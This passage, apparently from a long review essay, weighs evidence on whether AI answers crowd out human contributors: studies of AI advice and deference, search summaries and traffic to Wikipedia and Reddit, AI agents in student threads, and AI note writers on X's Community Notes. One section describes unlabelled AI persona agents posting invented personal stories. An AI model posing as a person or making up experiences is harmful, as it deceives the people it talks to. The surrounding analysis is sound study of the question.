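(BIT prints 1,081 for the click group, but this is more than the number who finished, and the total implies 1,018. BIT's summary also gives the anchoring shift in the shown group as 2,000. On either figure, the bias almost disappeared.)

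The shown group moved furthest from the control group on all four tasks, including the one where the advice was bad. When BIT tested the decoy question, Pip correctly identified the decoy but then recommended the option it was meant to promote. On a fifth task, a pair of moral dilemmas, only the reflective version had a significant effect, making people's answers to the two dilemmas more consistent. BIT then took the AI away and set two new problems, one sunk-cost and one decoy. The groups didn't differ significantly, so the advice hadn't measurably changed how people thought afterwards.

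The comparison between the click and shown groups is the most relevant one for forums, because both had the same AI available but only the shown group had to look at it. The number of people in the click group who used Pip could explain most of the gap between the groups, but BIT doesn't report it. If the advice had the same effect on everyone who read it, perhaps between a quarter and a half of the click group clicked, since that group showed about 27% of the shown group's effect on outcome bias, 39% on the decoy and 51% on sunk costs. This estimate is crude, because people who click probably differ from people who don't, and two of the click group's effects were too small to distinguish from chance. Still, it suggests that putting the AI first may work mainly by making sure people see it.

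The dropout rate is a serious problem. Pip took up to ten seconds to reply, and 30% of the shown group left before the end, compared with 6% of the control group. Those who stayed were younger, less likely to have a job and more likely to have an above-median income. BIT found that under worst-case assumptions about the people who left, some of the results could shrink a lot or even reverse. Although that is a worst case and the effects on anchoring and outcome bias are large, the exact effect sizes are unreliable.

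### When the advice is wrong

BIT's participants had to give an answer, but someone asking on a forum can also decide the problem is still unsolved and wait for someone else. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied a situation closer to this by letting people decline to answer, in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose details that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Stronger models often got five of the six right, so the experiments show how people treat wrong advice, but not how often they will encounter it.

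In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could choose to ask the AI. In a repeat with prerecorded AI answers, the corresponding rates were 44% and 3%.

In the next experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. Access to the AI still cut the rate of declining from 21% to 2%. Confidence also rose, from 38 to 74 on a 100-point scale with money at stake and from 30 to 76 without it.

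The last two experiments are the most useful for comparing advice people seek with advice that appears unasked. They were almost identical, except that people had to request the AI's answer in Study 3, while it appeared automatically beside every question in Study 4.

| | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
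| On request, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Unasked, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Unasked, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Unasked advice suppressed "I don't know" about as much as advice on request. At first this seems to contradict BIT's experiment, where making people consult the AI mattered a great deal. But when people in Study 3 had no money at stake, they asked the AI about 5.3 of the six questions on average. Nearly everybody was already looking at it, so showing it automatically could hardly add much. A default should matter more where fewer people would have asked, for example among askers who never use chatbots. (Studies 3 and 4 also used different participants, so small differences between them don't mean much.)

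Putting 10 cents at stake helped a little. People in Study 3 consulted the AI less often, and in both studies, people with access to AI got more answers right than when no money was at stake. But they still did much worse than people who had no AI.

The fall in correct answers is the most worrying result for error correction. If the AI had only filled gaps in people's knowledge, they would have given more wrong answers but just as many right ones. They gave fewer right ones, so some people who knew the answer or could have worked it out must have accepted the AI's mistake instead of catching it.

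Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether people would defer as much to an AI that is usually right. People would probably defer at least as much, though deferring to such an AI would also be more sensible.

### Does it help to judge first?

People who form their own view before seeing an AI's answer have something to compare it with. If this helps them catch errors, a site could make its AI answers safer just by showing them later. The ideal test would show two groups the same wrong AI answer, one group before they had committed to a judgement and the other after. Several recent experiments have studied similar questions, but they don't isolate the effect of timing.

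In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, people who saw wrong AI suggestions made more mistakes on those questions than a control group who saw none. Adding the AI's written reasoning made this worse, while highlighting parts of the text had no clear effect. This matters for forums because an AI reply normally comes with an explanation.

Another approach is to let people use AI without seeing its answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which human judgement was most needed. Seeing the model's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, the gain was 5 points, which could easily be chance. The paper calls this overreliance, though the results don't show that wrong answers made people less accurate. Other participants worked on smaller parts of the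 problem without seeing the model's answers. They didn't show this imbalance, but where the AI was right they scored 25 points lower than people who saw its answers. Hiding the answer may therefore protect people's independence, but it can also deprive them of a lot of correct help.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) comes closer to the question of order. In one of its three studies, participants solved visual puzzles in stages. Revealing the AI's prediction improved their accuracy, and adding an explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. How well people recovered from the AI's mistakes varied between tasks. On questions from the US law school admission test, explanations from a language model led to the most agreement when the AI was right and the best recovery when it was wrong, so explanations don't always make people more likely to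 accept wrong answers. An exploratory analysis suggests that people's initial confidence may affect whether they follow an AI that disagrees with them, though keeping their own answer helps only when the AI is wrong.

Making people stop and think may not be enough to help them spot an AI's errors. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several prompts designed to make people examine an AI's plan before accepting it. Few of the differences in how well people spotted errors were statistically significant.

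Judging first probably helps people who already know something about the subject, since they have a view worth defending. In the film experiments, people without AI got about 27% of the answers right. People who judged first could have formed those correct answers before seeing the AI's mistake, though they might not have stuck to them. A forum has a further advantage over a laboratory, because an answer posted before the AI's stays visible in the thread even if the person who wrote it later changes their mind.

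### From deciders to volunteers

The people in these experiments were mostly deciding what to believe or choose for themselves, so they are a reasonable stand-in for readers and, up to a point, for askers. An asker who accepts the AI's reply resembles a participant who stops saying "I don't know". But askers can test a suggested fix, while participants answering the film questions got no such feedback.

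Answerers are in a different position because doing nothing was already their default before AI arrived, since nobody has to answer a stranger. An AI reply can make not answering seem more reasonable, because the asker appears to have some help already. Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults worked about equally well whether the choice mainly benefited the person making it or somebody else. That suggests defaults can also affect decisions to help others, but accepting a preset donation takes much less effort than spending half an hour on someone's database problem.

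Participants in the film experiments were readier to answer when they had AI, so a literal reading of the results predicts, if anything, more answers from people. On a forum, this could mean more confident replies from people who know very little, which is the flood of poor answers that Burtch and colleagues worried about, but it wouldn't mean more help from experts.

Volunteers also choose which questions to answer, usually ones they know something about, while Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately picked questions that people would find hard. An expert should be better at rejecting a bad answer and may even enjoy doing so. Lundblad, for example, wrote an answer because the existing one had flaws. A wrong AI reply could therefore draw a correction from someone who would not have answered an empty thread.

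Participants did better when mistakes cost them money, but volunteers lose nothing if they read a wrong AI answer and move on, and they may lose votes and some pride if they dispute an AI answer and turn out to be mistaken. Participants in these experiments couldn't reply to anyone, so measuring whether people dispute an answer or move on requires studying threads where they can reply. Measuring lost visits requires experiments on what people click in search results.

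## What happens to a community when search engines put AI summaries above it?

Google said its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, passed 2.5 billion monthly users in June 2026 (EconoTimes, *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*, 2026). An Overview can keep people from visiting a forum by answering their question on the results page. It can also bring in new visitors by citing and linking to a community they would never have found on their own.

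Three studies from 2026 have tried to measure these effects. An experiment on Google users and a study of Wikipedia measure reading, by counting clicks and visits. Only the third, a study of Reddit, measures contributing, by counting comments but not corrections.

### What people click when the summary disappears

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on visits. Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 people in the US who used Chrome on a desktop computer and had them install a browser extension for two weeks. The extension randomly assigned 396 of them to ordinary Google and 374 to a version without AI Overviews, where the other results moved up to fill the gap. The other 295 got AI Mode, a conversational version of Google. In each of the first two groups, more than 95% of people noticed no change or weren't sure.

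Google produced an Overview for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times per search if they saw the Overview and 0.61 times if the extension hid it, so Overviews cut clicks by 38%. These searches ended without such a click 72% of the time with the Overview and 54% of the time without it. On searches that didn't trigger an Overview, the two groups behaved almost identically, which suggests the random assignment worked.

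People with Overviews didn't search more, so extra searches didn't make up for the lost clicks. Across all searches, with or without an Overview, the ordinary Google group clicked 19% less (0.52 clicks per search, compared with 0.64).

The lost clicks seem to include people who would have stayed to read, whom a forum is more likely to miss than those who glance at a thread and leave. A revised version of the study puts the loss at 39.8%. In an article about it, Agarwal and Sen report that visitors in both groups spent similar amounts of time on the sites they reached and were about equally likely to leave at once. If Overviews had mainly kept away the least interested people, the remaining visits should have been longer. Links inside the Overviews drew only about 8% of all clicks, so being cited doesn't seem to bring a site many readers.

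The Overview's position seems to matter a great deal. When it was at the top of the page, people clicked 0.32 times per search, compared with 0.60 times when the extension hid it. When it was lower down, they clicked 0.68 times with it and 0.69 times without it. Google chooses the position, so these may be different kinds of search, and only an experiment that moved the same Overview up and down the page could show whether position caused the difference. But people clicked at fairly similar rates on both kinds of search when the Overviews were hidden, so it seems unlikely that Overviews were at the top mainly when people didn't want to click anyway.

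The trade publication PPC Land reports that the revised study also split searches by purpose. Hiding the Overview added 0.26 clicks to searches for information but had no clear effect on searches for a particular site or for something to buy. A forum's regulars, who often go straight to the site or search for it by name, are probably less affected than strangers who paste an error message into Google.

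### Wikipedia lost some of its readers

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used a natural experiment, which relies on an outside event in place of random assignment. Google gave Overviews to all US users in May 2024 but released them later in Germany and France. Many readers of English Wikipedia are American, so the researchers compared visits from search engines to its articles with those to the German or French versions of the same articles. This difference-in-differences design compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group over the same period.

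Each comparison covered about half a million articles. After the launch, search visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French, a loss of roughly 100 million visits a month. Many readers of English Wikipedia live outside the US, and most searches didn't produce an Overview, so the effect on people who saw one was probably larger.

Language editions can also drift apart for other reasons. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found no steady drift before the launch, and no significant drop when they pretended that Google had launched Overviews in March. Their result would hold if each later monthly drift was no more than 40% of the largest one before the launch for German, or 35% for French. They consider this robust, but the margin isn't huge.

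An earlier version of the paper, from February 2026, put the loss at about 15%, and other researchers still cite that figure. It counted page views of every kind and compared English with Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese. It also compared changes in the number of views instead of percentage changes, which is a problem because the English articles had nearly ten times as many views. By that version's averages, views fell by 17% in English and 14% in the other four languages combined, a difference of only 3 percentage points. But the average English article lost 242 views a day, while the average article in the other languages lost about 21, and the 15% comes from that difference.

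The newer estimate of about 5% is more believable, because it compares percentages and counts only visits from search engines. But it still depends on the comparison language. With Japanese as the comparison, the newer method gives a loss of 16.5% up to July 2024. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan treat this as supporting evidence on the direction of the effect, since the Japanese edition has a very different audience.

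They didn't measure editing. Losing around 5% of search visits is much milder than the block that discouraged contributors to Chinese Wikipedia, and Wikipedia's editors may not have noticed the loss.

### Reddit gained comments

In *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026) used Reddit communities (subreddits) devoted to adult material as the comparison group, because Google doesn't allow Overviews to cite them. Google includes both general and adult subreddits in its ordinary results.

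They tracked 70,683 general and 34,329 adult communities from January 2024 to July 2025. They counted a community as adult if Reddit or its moderators had flagged more than half of its posts in December 2023 as adult. Their main start date is 15 August 2024, when Google extended Overviews from the US to the UK, India, Japan, Indonesia, Mexico and Brazil. These are the average daily figures per community:

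| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments, general communities | 105.4 | 114.5 | +9.2 |
| Comments, adult communities | 32.3 | 28.8 | −3.4 |
| Commenters, general communities | 53.6 | 60.0 | +6.4 |
| Commenters, adult communities | 13.0 | 12.7 | −0.3 |

Relative to adult communities, general ones gained 12.6 comments and 6.7 commenters a day, or 12.0% and 12.4% of their earlier averages. Since both rose by about the same proportion, the increase came mostly from more people commenting rather than the same people commenting more. The number of new posts showed no clear change. Posts on a help forum are mostly questions and comments are mostly answers, so these results are roughly the opposite of what we would expect from the displacement argument.

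Comments rose by about 10% in the largest communities and by 56% in those with 239 to 2,080 subscribers. Zhang and colleagues think AI Overviews led people to "hidden gems" that ordinary search results and Reddit's own recommendations had missed.

Zhang and colleagues also had an AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, sort the communities into two types. A community was fact-based if people could get most of its value from the posts alone, and experience-based if they needed the comments. Experience-based communities gained 17.6 comments a day and fact-based ones 7.7. Zhang and colleagues argue that a summary can replace a fact but not a discussion, so people who see a summary of a discussion want to read it in full.

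This is plausible, but the comparison uses comment counts, so communities that were already busier would tend to show larger gains. The sorting rule also fits help forums poorly because their answers are typically in the comments. It could label a forum experience-based even if every question has a factual answer.

### Are adult communities a fair comparison?

General and adult communities share the same website, apps and recommendation system but are otherwise not very similar. Many adult communities exist mainly to share pictures and videos. Earlier research that Zhang and colleagues cite found that about 98% of people who take part in adult communities don't appear in general ones. This makes it unlikely that Overviews moved commenters from one group to the other, but it also means that people in the two groups may have had different reasons to become more or less active.

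The difference in size causes a problem here too. The method assumes that without Overviews, both groups would have gained or lost the same number of comments. If every community on Reddit had grown by 10%, general communities would have gained 10.5 comments a day and adult ones 3.2, and the method would have produced an estimated effect of 7% even if Overviews had no effect. In fact, adult communities shrank, and comparing percentages would increase the estimated effect on comments to about 22%. But the result clearly depends on the choice of method. More than a quarter of the estimated gain in comments also comes from the decline in adult communities. The result for commenters is more reliable, since the number of people commenting in adult communities barely changed.

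Zhang and colleagues found no steady difference in trend between the groups from January to July 2024. The result for comments would lose statistical significance if later departures from the shared trend exceeded 30% of the largest departure before August. For commenters, the threshold is 50%.

A bigger worry is that Google changed its ordinary rankings on the study's start date, 15 August 2024, when it announced a major update in *What to know about our August 2024 core update* (2024). SISTRIX, a company that tracks how prominently websites appear in search results, found that Reddit gained more visibility in the UK than any other site. The marketing publication ClickZ used SISTRIX data to report a large jump for Reddit in the US as well. If the update mainly promoted ordinary links to general communities, it would have produced the same pattern as Overviews.

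Zhang and colleagues didn't test this update, but they tested an earlier one from March 2024, which also brought Reddit a lot of search traffic. General communities did not pull ahead of adult ones in the following 30 days. This is somewhat reassuring, although 30 days is a short time for new visitors to become commenters, and the gain after August didn't peak until February 2025. General communities had also started to gain on adult ones between May and July 2024, after the US launch of Overviews and before the August update. Overviews therefore seem likely to have helped Reddit's general communities somewhat, but the 12% probably includes some effect from better rankings.

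### When the summary becomes a conversation

AI Mode lets people ask follow-up questions without leaving Google. Zhang and colleagues extended their data to December 2025 to see what happened after its worldwide launch on 21 August 2025. Before the launch, experience-based communities had gained 9.5 more comments a day than fact-based ones. After it, the experience-based communities lost that advantage, and their advantage in number of commenters fell by 59%.

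The study's estimates, when combined, show that the total gain in experience-based communities fell from about 17 comments a day to under 5. By November 2025, the gain across all general communities was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a conversation with AI can replace much of what people wanted from a discussion on Reddit. The gain held steady from April to July 2025 and fell only after the launch, so they reject the explanation that people had come to trust AI answers more. A change in the comparison group doesn't explain the fall either. Reddit began age checks in the UK in late July, but these should have reduced activity in adult communities and made general ones look better by comparison.

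Something besides AI Mode probably helped cancel out the 12% gain in comments. *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026) reports that AI Mode accounted for only 6.8% of searches in October 2026 data from the analytics firm Similarweb, and it was presumably less popular a year earlier. Even if 7% of searches had moved to AI Mode in autumn 2025 and none of them had led to Reddit, Reddit would have lost only about 7% of its visits from Google. That loss would be unlikely to cancel out the gain unless the people who switched commented unusually often. Some Americans had also had access to AI Mode since May, while the gain was still holding steady.

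The results from Agarwal and Sen's third group support the direction of the effect, but not its size. People whose searches all went to AI Mode clicked through to outside sites 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.52 on ordinary Google. But many dropped out or found a way around the extension, and those who stayed were much less satisfied with Google than the other groups. People who choose AI Mode may therefore behave differently.

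### Why Reddit and Wikipedia might differ

The Reddit and Wikipedia results don't necessarily conflict, because a site can lose readers and gain contributors at the same time. Suppose 1,000 people visit a community each day and 10 of them comment. Overviews keep away 200 people who only wanted a quick fact, but bring in two who want to join the discussion. The community now has 802 visitors and 12 commenters. Reddit could have lost visits this way while its comments rose. Agarwal and Sen mention that Reddit's shareholders have sued the company over concerns that Overviews were taking its traffic.

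The type of content probably matters as well. Someone who wants to know when a battle took place has no reason to open the Wikipedia article once Google has given the date, but someone wondering whether to move to Paris may want to read many people's opinions. Content type can't be the whole explanation, though, because Reddit's fact-based communities also gained comments, when they should have gained nothing or shrunk if summaries mainly replaced facts. Better search rankings could have helped both types of community.

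A technical help forum's answers are mostly factual, like Wikipedia's, but people can discuss them, as on Reddit. I expect such a forum to lose readers with routine questions, and I wouldn't count on a gain in comments like Reddit's to make up for the loss.

The Reddit result suggests that putting AI answers first in search results doesn't have to reduce contributions if the answers are short and the discussion offers something more. The apparent harm came later, from AI Mode, which people often chose to open. This suggests that the depth of the conversation with the AI matters as well as the position of its answer. AI Mode is closer to private substitution because people's follow-up questions never reach Reddit.

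Google is making this distinction harder to study. AI Mode, Overviews and ordinary search are becoming one product, according to *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (Haynes, 2026). *How Google Is Quietly Turning Millions of People Into AI Users* (Chow, 2026) describes how Google has made it easier to go from search results to an AI conversation. A person can now see an AI answer without asking for one and start a conversation from it, so the gains Reddit saw from short summaries in 2024 and early 2025 may not return.

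## Do people still contribute after an AI has replied first?

Unlike search summaries, which affect people before they reach a forum, an AI reply inside a thread affects people already there, including the few who came to help. A search in December 2026 found no trial that randomly puts AI answers first on an expert forum and counts people's later contributions, though Microsoft could run one with First Answer.

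The closest evidence comes from experiments in which AI joined or assisted small group discussions, and from Community Notes, where AI programs and volunteers now write corrections for the same posts on X.

### AI agents in a student discussion

*AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026) describes an experiment from November 2026. Over four days, 221 students on a marketing course at a US university discussed Thanksgiving memories in nine online threads for extra credit. Three threads had no AI. Three had "generic" AI agents with no particular character, and three had "persona" agents, each with an age, a gender and a writing style modelled on Reddit users. After every two human comments, the software picked one of the thread's four agents and gave it a chance to respond. The students knew that AI might take part, but the AI's comments were not labelled.

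| | No AI | Generic agents | Persona agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 73 | 74 | 74 |
| Posted but got no reply | 63% | 27% | 21% |
| Replies to other students, per student | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Replies to the AI, per student | – | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Comments per student | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Posted a second time | 56% | 55% | 58% |

Far fewer students went without a reply when AI was present, mostly because the AI agents answered about 70% of the students in their threads. The rows on the students' own behavior are more informative about crowding out.

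With generic agents, students replied to each other about a quarter less than in the human-only threads, and nearly half the replies they wrote went to the AI. The generic agents asked a question in 68% of their comments, which probably drew some of those replies. With persona agents, students replied to each other as much as they did without AI. Neither kind of agent changed the number of comments per student much, so the generic agents seem to have shifted students' attention from each other to the AI rather than discouraged them from commenting.

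These differences are small in absolute terms. The gap between 0.48 and 0.35 is about nine replies across three threads, which one talkative group could account for. Students in the same thread also influence each other, so the experiment is closer to comparing three threads with three other threads than to comparing 73 people with 74.

In Chakraborty and colleagues' study, the share of students who posted a second time was almost the same in all three conditions, even though nobody in the human-only threads got a reply within five minutes. This suggests that quick AI replies did not keep many people talking. The researchers conclude that timely replies keep people in a discussion, since students who got one within five minutes usually posted again. A more likely explanation is that students who were still on the page had a better chance of both seeing a quick reply and posting again.

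Students' comments resembled each other less in the threads with AI, with an average similarity score of about 0.30 instead of 0.40. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports a similar result from two much larger randomised experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 participants. Groups of four or five discussed AI in healthcare for ten minutes while a bot added arguments that nobody had raised. The range of arguments grew, even when the bot was labelled as AI.

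These results are hard to apply to a help forum. A correct answer to a technical question removes much of the reason to write a second one, but people can still share their own Thanksgiving stories after reading someone else's. The AI also joined in after people had started, and students had to post at least one comment whatever it did. No one had the chance to catch the AI in an important mistake, so the experiment didn't test whether people would correct it.

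The persona agents, which did best at preserving human replies, would also be a poor model for a technical site. They wrote in the first person in 94% of their comments and told personal stories. An agent that did this on Stack Overflow would be making up experiences with bugs.

### When AI helps people write

Volunteers might also use AI to write their own replies. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) tested this with 680 people in the US, in groups of five on a purpose-built discussion site. Each group discussed cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income for ten minutes each. Some groups had no AI, and the others had one of four tools: a chatbot, suggested replies, feedback on drafts, or "conversation starters" that proposed something to say. The AI never posted under its own name.

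All four tools made comments longer and led to more "dislike" reactions. With the chatbot, for example, the average comment grew from about 19 words to 29. Only the conversation starters significantly raised the chance that a comment would get a reply. People in both the conversation-starter and chatbot groups rated the comments they read as less informative and lower in quality.

On a forum, then, AI could keep up the number of human replies while making them worse. Counting replies alone would not show this. Møller and colleagues also found that participants in the groups with AI thought around 40% of the others were using it, compared with about 14% in the groups without it. Volunteers may not bother to argue with someone they suspect of pasting in chatbot text, as the complaint under Microsoft's post suggested.

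### A course assistant that worked outside the forum

University courses often have a forum where students and staff answer questions, and these forums are small, fairly stable peer communities. The University of California, Berkeley gave students on a large introductory programming course a GPT-4 assistant called 61A Bot. *Oversight in Action* (Qiao, Denny and Giacaman, 2025) summarises a report on more than 100,000 interactions with it. Students finished their homework faster, and there was a "notable decrease" in posts on the course forum.

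61A Bot worked inside the command-line tool that students used to check their code, so they got help before they had any reason to post on the forum. The fall in posts is therefore private substitution. It doesn't show that AI replies drive out human ones, because the bot never replied on the forum and a count of posts doesn't tell us whether the questions students still posted there got fewer human answers each.

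The Berkeley team noticed that instructors could see less of what students were struggling with. Classmates would also see less, and they can't answer or learn from a question they never see. Qiao and colleagues instead built a bot that drafts forum answers for an instructor to approve.

### AI writers on Community Notes

Community Notes is the only large site in this evidence where AI and volunteers do the same job side by side, in public, with open data. Some volunteers propose notes, which are short corrections with sources, for posts they think are misleading, and many more rate the proposals. X displays a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree find it helpful, which in practice takes about ten ratings.

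AI writers joined in September 2025. They can propose notes, but people still rate them. A volunteer who opens a post to correct it may now find an AI's note already there, labelled as AI, much as someone on Microsoft Q&A may find an AI answer. Unlike on Microsoft Q&A, the public sees the AI's note only after volunteers have approved it.

The AI writers took over a large part of the work within months. By November 2025, the most prolific contributor was an AI with 174 helpful notes, compared with 105 for the leading human, according to Indicator's *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Most AI notes now come from X's own program, the Community Writer. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly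 Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that this program wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones over four weeks in June.

In Indicator's view, the AI writers are replacing the people who were supposed to make up the community. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, replied that people clearly value the AI's notes. Coleman and other X employees wrote the paper with Miller. It describes AI note writing as "additive on top of human note writers".

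Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% between the four weeks before AI writers arrived and the four weeks to 20 September 2026. They also report that the Community Writer was first on 60% of the posts where it and somebody else both proposed a note that stayed up. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had no human proposal and 30% had no AI proposal.

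The 86% rise comes from a before-and-after comparison. X kept no posts free of AI for comparison, so the number of displayed notes might have risen or fallen anyway. The total also includes the AI's own notes, so it could have risen by 86% even if people contributed less.

The paper's figures allow a rough estimate of what happened to the human part. Suppose that X used to display notes on 100 posts a day, all by people, and now does so on 186. Applying the June percentages to those 186 posts gives this breakdown:

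| Who proposed a note | Whose note X displayed | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Only people | People's | 56 |
| Both | Only people's | 20 |
| Both | The AI's, sometimes with a person's as well | 32 |
| Only AI | The AI's | 78 |

On this estimate, people proposed notes on 108 of the posts that ended up with a displayed note, slightly more than the 100 before AI arrived. They hadn't abandoned these posts. But fewer of their notes reached the public. The Community Writer's 52% share leaves at most 89 displayed notes for everyone else, and if hardly any posts display two notes, the human number is nearer 76. Human-written displayed notes would then have fallen by somewhere between a tenth and a quarter. (This assumes that the June percentages still held in September. If the AI's share had kept growing, people lost more.)

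So "additive" describes the number of posts that get a correction much better than it describes the number of corrections published under people's own aliases.

### Did volunteers write fewer notes?

*AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the think tank R Street, looked at all the notes people proposed, whether or not X displayed them. Between September 2025 and February 2026, AI notes rose from 93 a month to 8,109, while human notes rose from 59,880 to 69,401. Purnell concludes that AI did not appear to be displacing human writers. The total for human notes fell to 54,433 in March, but the data end on about the 23rd, so the daily rate had hardly changed.

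This is reasonable evidence against crowding out when AI was writing about a tenth of the notes, but it doesn't show what happened once AI was writing nearly half.

Miller and colleagues don't give a total for human notes in June, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The Community Writer submitted notes on about 40,000 posts in those 28 days, and its notes made up 41% of all proposals. Everyone else, including other AI writers, must have proposed about 58,000 notes, or up to 63,000 if the Community Writer often submitted two notes on the same post. In February, which also had 28 days, people alone wrote more than 69,000 notes. Human writing therefore seems to have fallen by at least a tenth between February and June, and by more if we exclude the other AI writers' notes.

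That could be the beginning of crowding out, but it could also reflect a quieter news season or a slight difference in how the two studies count. February was also unusually busy, and the June figure looks ordinary compared with September 2025, when people were writing about 56,000 notes every 28 days. The safest reading is that a winter peak had faded and people were still proposing roughly as many notes as before AI writers arrived.

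### Would anyone have written the other notes?

The posts on which only AI proposed a note are the hardest to interpret. Volunteers might never have written notes on these posts, in which case the AI's notes are a pure gain. But a volunteer may also have intended to write a note and left after seeing that the AI had already written one.

Miller and colleagues call the AI's work additive, but they also infer from the missing human proposals that contributors saw the AI's note, found it helpful and decided not to write an alternative. If those contributors would otherwise have written something, the AI's note replaced their work rather than adding to it, which is crowding out. This may be harmless, since a second note making the same point is of little use.

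There are reasons to expect that AI writers both replace some human notes and add notes to posts that people would have missed. X sends AI writers posts that users have asked about, and the widest of these feeds covers 73% of the posts on which people earned a displayed note. The Community Writer then uses a model to choose the posts most likely to end up with a displayed note, whoever writes it, so it targets posts where human notes tend to succeed. But replacement alone could not have raised the number of noted posts from 100 to 186. Even if people would have covered a third of the 78 posts that only AI wrote about, the AI would still have added more than 50.

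X could find this out fairly easily, because it already lets the Community Writer submit a second note on a random 10% of posts. If X kept AI notes off another random 10%, it could count how many of those posts volunteers corrected on their own.

### The decline that came first

Volunteers were already becoming less likely to keep writing notes before any AI wrote one. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025), whose data now run to June 2026, tracks volunteers from their first note. Of those who started in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later, compared with 34% of those who started in the first half of 2024 and 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024. The drop from 40% to 34% was complete before AI writers arrived. The drop from 34% to 31% overlaps with their first few months, when they wrote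 very little.

The share of notes that raters found helpful has also been falling since May 2024, so blaming AI for the whole difference between 2024 and 2026 would overstate its effect. A comparison could understate the effect too, because a community that is already losing people could be easier to discourage.

According to the displacement argument, volunteers leave when they lose recognition. Community Notes is an unusually good place to test this because X displays a note only if its helpfulness score reaches about 0.4. A note that scores 0.41 is probably not much better than one that scores 0.39, but X displays only the first. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues therefore compared newcomers whose first note just reached the threshold with newcomers whose first note just missed it. If recognition matters, the first group should have been more likely to write again.

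Researchers found no clear effect of getting published on whether first-time authors wrote again. Of about 134,500 first-time authors, 72% wrote at least one more note.

This counts against the idea that people will quit once AI notes start taking the public slots, but it isn't decisive. The scores were calculated after all the ratings were in, so some of the "near misses" may have been displayed for a while. Prolific authors may also be a bigger concern than newcomers. The top 1% of authors have written 36% of the helpful notes since 2024, and someone who has had hundreds of notes published may care much more about no longer being published than someone who has just written their first.

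Some volunteers write without expecting a public audience. X never displays notes that defend a post as accurate, but contributors wrote 2,981 of them on posts that Wack and Warren sampled in early 2026 for *Fact-check?* (2026). Other contributors can read these notes, which may help stop a bad correction from being shown publicly.

### The advantage of going first

A correct early answer is hard to overtake on both Stack Overflow and Community Notes. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts.

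On posts with both human and AI notes, people wrote 66% of the human notes before the AI note appeared. People could write a note at any time, but AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it. The typical human note received 51 ratings, and the typical AI note received 22. X's formula lowers the scores of notes with few ratings by pulling them towards zero. X displayed 18% of the human notes and 13% of the AI notes.

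Raters preferred the AI's notes, so quality doesn't explain that gap. Politically moderate raters scored the AI's notes about 10 points higher than people's on a 100-point scale. The advantage was smaller at the political extremes, and most people who rated both kinds of note on the same post gave them equal marks. When AI and human notes were written at about the same time, the AI's notes didn't get fewer ratings. This suggests that people's notes did better partly because they were earlier. Gong and Wu's *Characterizing AI Fact-Checkers and Their Contributions on Community Notes* (2026), which covers all the AI writers on the site, also found a first-mover advantage.

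By June the order had reversed, and the Community Writer was first on most of the posts that other writers also noted. X's widest feed shows some posts to AI writers within nine minutes of publication. The head start that used to help volunteers now mostly helps the AI. This could explain why people seem to write on as many of the noted posts as before but get fewer of their notes displayed.

Even the 60% figure understates how often the AI writes first, because it excludes every post where the AI wrote a note and no person added one afterward. Crowding out would be strongest on those posts.

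### Are people still checking the AI?

If AI writes the first draft of most corrections, raters may be the volunteers who matter most for accuracy. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues counted about 605,000 people a month who write or rate notes, of whom only about 40,000 write them.

Raters still made useful judgements about whether a note was needed after AI began writing notes. In Li and Bakker's data, people who were unhappy with a note marked it as incorrect about equally often whether an AI (24%) or a person (23%) had written it, but they were more likely to say that an AI note wasn't needed (37% compared with 26%). Often the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally and tried to correct it. Purnell found the same complaint across AI writers in general.

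However, objecting is very easy on Community Notes. Raters choose a rating and tick reasons from a list, and the site doesn't show who disagreed with whom. On a question-and-answer site, someone who spots an error in an AI answer has to write a comment explaining it. The willingness of X's raters to criticise AI therefore doesn't show that Stack Overflow's readers would do the same.

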